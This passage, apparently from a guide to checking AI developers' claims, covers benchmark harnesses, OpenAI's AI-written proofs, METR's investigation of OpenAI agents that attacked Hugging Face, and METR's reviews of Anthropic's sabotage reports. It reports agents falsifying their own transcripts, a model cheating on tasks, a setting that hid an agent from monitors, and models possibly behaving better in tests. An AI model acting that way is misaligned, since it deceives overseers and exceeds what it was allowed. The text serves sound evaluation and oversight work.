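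METR agreed that Anthropic could keep the estimate out of the public report for commercial reasons. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added to the report that it had shared such an estimate with its reviewers. METR considered this estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 to be the only redacted material relevant to its own assessment. The outsiders who saw the estimate could not confirm it.

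### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, an outside organization, ARC Prize, had already tested it on ARC-AGI-3, its set of simple video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize ran the model in two different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

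In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
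|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did without those features at maximum effort.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9% score. Many reports then compared it with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played in the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that the two scores came from different harnesses and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. When both models used the same harness, Astra scored about eight times as much as Sol, rather than the nearly thirteen times suggested by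 the mixed comparison.

The announcement also quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark" because it beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize's page, Astra did this in the Provider Adapter harness. The baseline for each level was the median number of moves among people who finished it, so those who gave up did not affect it. The Japanese version of the announcement changes Kamradt's "our" baseline to one that OpenAI set. Its readers would think that the developer had chosen the standard for its own model, when an outsider had chosen it.

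Which score to use depends on the claim. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare models from different companies. The higher score is better for judging the most that a model can do, because customers and attackers will use whatever software makes it perform best. However, ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that the adapter preserved, which makes it harder to explain how the model won.

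ARC Prize publishes its testing software and some of the games, so outsiders can repeat part of the test if they can pay for it. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000. Neither score shows how Astra would do outside games with fixed rules. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

A reporter who hears a score from an employee should ask which harness and effort setting produced it, and what an older model scored under the same conditions. An employee who quotes 99.9% without these details may be honest and still give the reporter a wrong idea of how much progress has been made.

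### OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Checking them has been slow, even though mathematics should be the easiest field in which to check a developer's claims, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. OpenAI had also translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step follows from the ones before it, but this has settled less than one might expect.

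OpenAI made its first correction within a day of releasing the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, revised 14 more. Manuscripts that seem to support each other can therefore share an error, as can sources who all heard the same story.

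Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. The table shows what an outsider learns when Lean accepts such a version.

| Question | Does a successful Lean check settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement follow from the definitions and axioms in the file? | Yes, barring a bug in the checker |
| Does the formal statement mean the same as the one in the paper? | No, a mathematician has to compare them |
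| Is the proof in the paper correct? | Only if it matches the formal proof |
| Is the result new or important? | No |
| Did the model find it without human help? | No |

A formal statement can mean something different from what it appears to mean. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero by default, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof is valid, but a reader who took the symbols in their usual sense would believe something false, since 3 − 5 is −2 in ordinary arithmetic.

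A similar mismatch has turned up in OpenAI's most famous result. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they do not match. In one lemma (a smaller result used in the main proof), OpenAI's written proof claims a stronger estimate than the Lean file does, so the Lean check does not show that the written proof is right. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, and that OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If the Lean solution is real, the theorem is true, and the mistake was to treat the code as a check on the written proof.

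Human readers have to check the manuscripts that have no Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unverified proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean version. An error rate of one in twenty would mean that about 11 of those are wrong.

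Few people can find those errors. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found only one with a formal check, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. That is far below OpenAI's 42%, though Buzzard counted manuscripts in one field and OpenAI counts main results in all fields.

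Lean also can't check whether somebody else had the idea first. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in an earlier set of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". According to Scientific American, experts then found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. That would make the statement about progress wrong even if every proof was correct.

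The manuscripts matter to a risk estimate mostly as evidence of what the model can do. Even one correct, new and difficult proof shows that AI can do such work. To judge how often the model succeeds, an outsider needs to know how many problems it tried, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the "denominator". OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each group of manuscripts answers one of them, the model produced a result that OpenAI thought worth publishing about 9% of the time. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. He is right that the total is not enough, because a 9% success rate means something quite different if the other 91% were easier.

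Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work that led to the proofs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that a panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and summaries of some of the model's reasoning. But it disclosed neither the prompts nor the model's name, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's statement that most results came from one fixed procedure, with some exceptions, and that people edited one of the papers to make it easier to read. To judge how independently the model worked, an evaluator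 has to trust this account or ask to see the original sessions.

The Navier–Stokes result has also led to a dispute about credit. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI denied it. A Lean file can't settle the dispute, because it would look the same whether or not the allegation is true. Access logs and dated drafts might.

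### Who discovered the enzyme system?

Anthropic faced a similar question about one of its claims. In September 2026, Reuters reported the company's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true, because "helped to discover" can mean anything from tidying up a group's notes to proposing an idea the group had missed for years. Biologists can test whether the enzymes work as described, and other laboratories can repeat the experiments, but the results would not show how much Claude contributed to the discovery, which is what matters for estimating what AI can do in biology.

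An evaluator would start by restating the claim in a form that could be false: "Claude proposed the function of these enzymes before anyone in the Copenhagen group had written it down or told Claude about it." If that is true, the complete conversation log should contain the proposal, and the group's earlier notebooks, drafts and emails should not. Anthropic can supply the log but does not control the notebooks. Both the group and Anthropic have an interest in the credit, so the group's dated documents are better evidence than its recollections.

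An evaluator could also give the raw data alone to perhaps 20 fresh copies of the same version of Claude, and the data with the group's findings to 20 others. If the model proposed the right function in 15 runs with the findings and in none without them, the group's work was probably essential. If it succeeded about equally often in both conditions, it could apparently have found the function from the data alone. The version matters because a newer model's training data might include the discovery.

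### Reading the records of the Hugging Face incident

The best evidence of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 is in the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI holds. The company let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research read them in its offices, in one of the first embedded assessments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about how the records limited what the investigators could conclude.

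The three researchers spent six days there, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had compiled the data.

For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a selection includes the agents that attacked but leaves out many that did not, so an evaluator could easily overestimate how common the behaviour was. METR raised this problem in its drafts. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the earlier set, using a broader search for agents that had taken part in the exchange of messages. METR says that each return visit substantially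 deepened its understanding and led it to revise the report.

METR also estimated how much was missing by taking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board. The estimate is rough because the sample was small. If METR had traced 92 of the 100 messages, for example, the true share could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. The estimate also covers only the main board. OpenAI said that board carried at least 95% of the messages sent through the same internal system, which METR found plausible but did not examine carefully. Some agents had also communicated in other ways.

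If the gaps in the records are random, they should hardly affect an estimate of how many agents joined the attack, but they could easily hide a single unusual event. The gaps may not be random, because some agents had tried to alter the records of what they did. METR estimates that more than 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified. All the cases it found were small tests that were easy to spot. It saw no sign that any agent had gone further, but it could not rule this out.

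The researchers could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it, even for its own researchers. With access, METR could have put the model back in the same situation with one change, such as telling it that its task was impossible, to see whether it still broke the rules. Instead, METR had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote at the time.

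Three people could not read all the transcripts. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, and many were longer, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them once. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR caught both mistakes but expects there were others. It also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it. If OpenAI had allowed another company's model access to the transcripts, METR could have reduced this risk by having that model repeat part of the analysis.

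OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to the report's conclusions was removed. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers be able to remove only sensitive information and that the evaluator keep editorial control. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and compared them unfavourably with the access that US transport accident investigators get. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

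The scope was also limited to seven questions that METR and OpenAI had agreed on, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI published its own report on the incident. METR did not see that report beforehand or try to confirm it, so readers can't assume that METR checked a statement because it appears in both reports.

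The investigation is far better evidence than a summary from OpenAI would have been, because METR could read the agents' reasoning directly, notice that the first selection of transcripts was too narrow, and get more. But OpenAI controlled which records existed and which left its servers, as the company in any such investigation would.

### Comparing two of Anthropic's measures

When the only figures available come from the developer, an evaluator can still compare one figure with another that the developer produced in a different way. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company has also reported, in a system card, that it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so the 26% figure alone doesn't show that AI progress at Anthropic has become much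 faster.

Simple arithmetic shows that both can be true. Let f be the share of the work that Claude leads, measured by how long it would take without AI. Let g be how many times faster that part has become, and h how many times faster the rest has become. If the parts of the work follow one another, the overall pace is

1 / (f/g + (1 − f)/h)

times what it would be without AI. With f at 26%, suppose that Claude does its part instantly and that nothing else changes. The work as a whole still takes 74% of the original time, so the pace rises by only about 35%. To double it, the remaining 74% of the work would also have to become about one and a half times as fast. If Claude does its own part only three times as fast as people would, the rest has to become about 1.8 times as fast.

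Even these figures may be too high, because Anthropic might count tasks instead of hours. If Claude leads 26 tasks that would each take an hour, and people lead 74 that each take ten, Claude leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the work by time. Waiting for chips may also limit how much research speeds up. The index is therefore weak evidence of a dramatic acceleration, though it could be an early warning of one. If Claude came to lead 80% of the work by time and did it very quickly, the pace could rise fivefold even if people worked no faster.

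The comparison only tests whether the two figures are consistent, because Anthropic produced both. It notes that it used its own models to rate the work for the index. If those models overrate Claude, the 26% is too high, and the finding about the pace would not reveal the error.

An evaluator with access could check the index directly by drawing 200 pieces of work at random, removing the models' ratings, and having two people judge each piece using a written definition of "leads". A result of 26% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The sample should mix work from February and August, with the dates hidden from the raters. Otherwise, the evaluator could not tell whether a rise in the ratings came from growth in Claude's role or from the raters' expectation of growth.

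Outsiders can partly observe the pace of progress at Anthropic. If it had doubled for long, the company's successive models should have improved noticeably faster on tests run by other organizations, provided the tests were still hard enough to tell the models apart. A larger supply of chips could also explain this faster improvement, and outsiders would need Anthropic's computing records to identify the cause.

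## From testimony and tests to a published estimate

By the end of an assessment, an evaluator may have an employee's statement, a test result and some records that nobody outside the developer has checked. The evaluator can use Bayes' rule to combine them into one probability. The evaluator then has to state the result in a form readers will understand, and may need the developer's consent to publish it.

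### Combining the evidence with Bayes' rule

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and an employee says it has not. (All figures in this example are invented.) The evaluator expects employees to say this 95% of the time when it is true. When it is false, the evaluator expects them to say it 50% of the time, because some would not know the model had crossed the threshold and others would not admit it.

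In 1,000 such cases, the model would have crossed the threshold in 100, and the employee would deny it in 50 of those. In the other 900, the employee would correctly deny it 855 times. Of the 905 denials, 50 would be wrong, so a denial lowers the estimate from 10% to 5.5%.

It is easier to add more evidence with odds, which are the chance that the model has crossed the threshold divided by the chance that it has not:

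new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if it has crossed) / (chance of the evidence if it has not)

The employee's denial multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. If four colleagues give the same answer and the evaluator treats all five as independent, the estimate falls to 0.4%. But if all five are repeating one briefing, the other four add nothing, and the estimate should stay at 5.5%, its value after the first denial. If the five answers provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, the estimate would be about 3%.

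Suppose the evaluator also runs a separate test and finds no sign of the ability. The test would give this result for 90% of models below the threshold and 10% of models above it, so this result divides the odds by nine. The estimate falls from 5.5% to 0.6%. The test shifts the odds as much as testimony from three or four independent employees.

The evaluator should then vary the assumptions to see which of them matter.

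| Change to the example | Estimate after the denial and the test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| The evaluator starts at 2% instead of 10% | 0.1% |
| The evaluator starts at 30% | 2.4% |
| Employees would deny a real crossing 90% of the time instead of 50% | 1.2% |
| The employee was only repeating the result of the same test | 1.2% |
| The test misses half of the models above the threshold instead of a tenth | 3.1% |
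| The evaluator starts at 30%, employees deny a crossing 90% of the time, and the test misses half | 18% |

The test's miss rate matters most here, followed by the starting estimate. The employee's honesty matters much less, because ignoring the employee's testimony altogether would raise the estimate only to 1.2%. In the last row, three moderately pessimistic changes together raise the estimate almost thirtyfold, an effect that varying one assumption at a time would miss.

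Real disputes are often about the same assumptions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR disagreed mainly about the miss rate, because it expected that the model could recognize Anthropic's artificial test scenarios and might therefore behave better in them than elsewhere. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. METR's list of the model's clearest misbehaviour includes cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

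Anthropic had also argued that the starting estimate should be low because Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR thought the changes in scale and training were too large for the older model's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one.

METR would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In the invented example, if a model above the threshold would get through those weeks unnoticed 40% of the time, and a model below it almost always would, the estimate would fall from 0.6% to about 0.3%. But a developer can't use this evidence to decide whether to release the model, because it only becomes available after release.

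These are all estimates of whether the model has crossed a threshold. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe, the evaluator would also need the chance that a model above the threshold would cause one, and there is far less evidence about that.

### METR's three ratings

METR did not give a probability in its reviews of Anthropic's reports. It rated each major claim in three ways.

| Rating | What METR considers | Possible results |
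|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of information | Whether the developer explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily have filled | Sufficient, significant issues or critical issues |
| Analytical rigor | Whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the developer is realistic about how strong its evidence is | Sufficient, significant issues or critical issues |
| Agreement with the claim | Whether evidence from the developer or elsewhere strongly supports the claim | METR used "agree", "mostly agree" and "uncertain" |

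A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's key conclusion, while a critical issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion.

The separate ratings let METR tell a developer, as a single grade could not, that its conclusion is probably right but its argument does not show it. METR did this in May 2026 with Anthropic's argument based on a survey of 16 of its staff.

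The definition of a critical issue has a weakness because it depends on whether METR disagrees with the conclusion. An argument that would fail on its own can get a milder rating if METR has other reasons to believe the conclusion. METR acknowledged that it would probably have rated some issues in the May review as critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had not supplied enough itself. The ratings would be more informative if METR rated the developer's argument as if the reader had no other evidence, and used the agreement rating for what it knows from elsewhere.

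### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thoroughly the evaluator investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, and a little non-public information about one system | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
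| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, internal safety documents and staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
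| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, inspections at short notice and records that reveal tampering | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

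An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor, so a high level does not mean that the company did well. The level mainly affects how much a reader should learn from a clean result. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious problem, and an auditor whose audit would not raise a false alarm truthfully writes "we found no serious problem". That result lowers the chance to about 6% if it comes from a shorter audit that would miss 60% of such problems, and to about 2% if it comes from a longer audit that would miss 20%.

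METR's sabotage review was probably closer to the first level than the second. METR saw unredacted documents and had its own measurements of the model, but it finished its first draft in two weeks and relied heavily on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Words and numbers

In October 2025, Anthropic described the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. Both used the same words about Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR's agreement in 2025 had depended partly on Opus 4 not being capable enough to do much damage, and Opus 4.6 was considerably more capable. The risk could have risen tenfold between the two reports and still fit the same description.

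Readers have long disagreed about what such phrases mean. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, described a well-known case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951, he and his colleagues wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". They had all approved that sentence, but when Kent later asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

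Defining probability words doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale on which "very unlikely" means a chance below 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which people interpreted sentences from the panel's reports. They tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. They did better when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the words. Budescu and other colleagues found the same advantage in a later study in 24 countries.

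An evaluator could therefore write "very unlikely (about 0.6%, and between 0.1% and 3% under the single changes we consider plausible)". The range addresses much of the concern some evaluators will have that such figures look more precise than the evidence allows, which would be a reasonable objection to "0.6%" alone. Writing "very low" instead involves the same guesses but gives readers no way to examine them. Evaluators may also fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), partly with readers of the BBC News website. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. They studied facts such as unemployment figures, so the result may not fully apply to forecasts of catastrophe.

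Reporters face the same problem when a source calls something "unlikely". They can ask the source for a percentage and a date, then print these with the original word. They should not choose the percentage themselves, because the source may have meant 40% or 1%. If the source won't give a number, the article can quote the word and mention the refusal. Headlines need particular care, because shortening "very low but not negligible" to "safe" removes the evaluator's deliberate qualification that some risk remains.

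### Who controls publication

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports went through publication review, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic removed anything. Because the arrangement was a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the publication of an entire review. It did not use this veto on either the sabotage review or the more critical review of May 2026. The May review had no redactions. In the sabotage review, METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

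Developers have good reasons to read a review before its release. Anthropic redacts its own reports where the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. An evaluator's report can cause the same harms. For example, METR found that changing one software setting could hide an AI agent from Anthropic's monitors, and publishing the details before a fix could have helped someone exploit the flaw. Evaluators also make mistakes, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors and respond to preliminary findings. They also want the companies' objections put on record so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

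A developer can correct errors and remove secrets without stopping the whole report, so none of these reasons requires a veto. The best argument for a veto is that it may persuade a reluctant developer to let evaluators in. Charnock and colleagues accept that an exit clause could have this effect. Such a clause lets a developer stop evaluators from publishing their findings, but not from disclosing that the assessment took place. They also point out that it would let the developer keep bad news from the public. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for such work, requires at minimum that evaluators keep full editorial control.

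Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 20 of them unfavourable, and developers block half of the unfavourable ones. The public sees 90 reviews, of which 11% are unfavourable instead of 20%. If the evaluators announced all 100 in advance, readers can at least see that ten are missing and ask why. While METR was reviewing the reports, Anthropic allowed it to say so publicly, so a veto would have been noticeable.

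A veto can also affect a review without being used, because an evaluator who fears one may soften a criticism before sending the draft. Readers would then see a published review with no redactions. There is no evidence that METR softened its criticism, and the May review was fairly harsh, but outsiders could not easily detect such a change. METR aims to limit future publication reviews to redactions, with no general veto.

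Narrower redaction rights still need limits. Charnock and colleagues report that Amodei proposed allowing developers to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. The "commercially sensitive" category is the most open to abuse, because evidence that a product is dangerous can hurt sales.

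METR also assesses the redactions in a developer's own report. It considers their scope, whether it agrees with the stated reasons, whether they balance the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affect any of METR's substantive disagreements. Anthropic had removed five passages from its sabotage report. METR thought publishing them would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it believed some information in one passage could have been public. Anthropic gave "public safety reasons" as its reason for removing one passage, but METR thought operational security was also a reason.

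However, counting redactions is a poor way to measure openness, because a company doesn't need to redact a fact it never put in the report. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published everything it told METR privately. The section on automated research that METR reviewed in May had no redactions, yet it relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

A developer may also avoid outside criticism by going without an external review. Anthropic's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can request one for the company's August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the Trust had not done so.

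### How Anthropic's sabotage report changed under review

Anthropic published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, and gave METR an unredacted version the next day. METR sent back a draft review on February 25. Anthropic revised its report and shared the new version on March 3. METR then updated its review and published both versions, so readers can compare them. The second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the issues that METR removed.

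| | Review of the February 11 version | Review of the March 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Rigor of the argument that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Sufficient |
| METR's agreement with that claim | Mostly agree | Agree |
| METR's agreement that the model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals | Uncertain | Uncertain |
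| METR's agreement that the overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

METR removed two significant issues. In the first, it had objected that Anthropic's argument focused on reinforcement learning as the source of dangerous goals, when such goals could also arise earlier, as the model learns to predict text or imitate examples. In the second, it had said Anthropic should specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in claims that someone could test and disprove.

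METR kept some of its related criticisms in its second review. It still mentions a relative lack of testable predictions about the long tasks that Opus 4.6 could complete, and it still objects that Anthropic relied on a small staff survey to show the limits of the model's abilities.

METR also changed its wording between its two reviews. In the first, it called the differences between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "significant enough" to prevent strong conclusions from the older model's behaviour. In the second, it called them "plausibly significant enough". The change is small, but a reader with only the final version would not know that METR had become less sure of this.

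METR settled some issues through private messages, and readers have to take its word for these. For instance, Anthropic had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, but that staff had checked that these looked no worse than the rest. Based on this and other information about the scans, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor.

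Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to. In another exchange, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but thought it slightly more likely that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

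The review clearly improved the report, but the model did not change between February and March. A reader who saw only the better ratings might conclude that Opus 4.6 had become safer, when Anthropic had only made a better case. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review, which covers the report as METR originally received it, and promises another update if the final public version differs in ways that affect its opinions.

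### Recording estimates so that others can score them

An evaluator should record each estimate with its date, its assumptions, the exact question and the evidence that would settle that question. A question like "Will anyone get this version of the model to complete these ten tasks by next June?" will have a clear answer, while "Has this model crossed the threshold?" may never have one.

Very small probabilities are hard to score, but the calculation behind one also implies larger probabilities that are easier to check. In the invented example, the evaluator put the chance of a crossing at 5.5% after hearing from the employee. The same calculation implies an 86% chance that the test will find no sign of the ability. The evaluator can write that forecast down before running the test and score it the same day. After several dozen such forecasts, a pattern of errors would start to show.

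Evaluators can also test some of the assumptions. METR recommends deliberately attacking Anthropic's review processes, including its monitoring and its scans of training environments. If testers planted 50 bad environments and the scan missed 15, the evaluator could replace a guessed miss rate with a measured one of 30%, though real problems might be harder to spot than planted ones.

Estimates also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings list the conditions they depend on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. METR wanted Anthropic to add to its sabotage report the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model on a large scale, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic had included this in 2025. If that condition stopped being true, readers would know that part of the argument needed to be reviewed.

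Corrections should leave the old version visible. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 begins with a dated list of changes, including a test score changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. Evaluators and newspapers could treat probabilities the same way, giving the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change. They should also deposit a dated copy of their forecasts with another organization before the results are known, so that nobody can quietly drop the ones that turned out badly.
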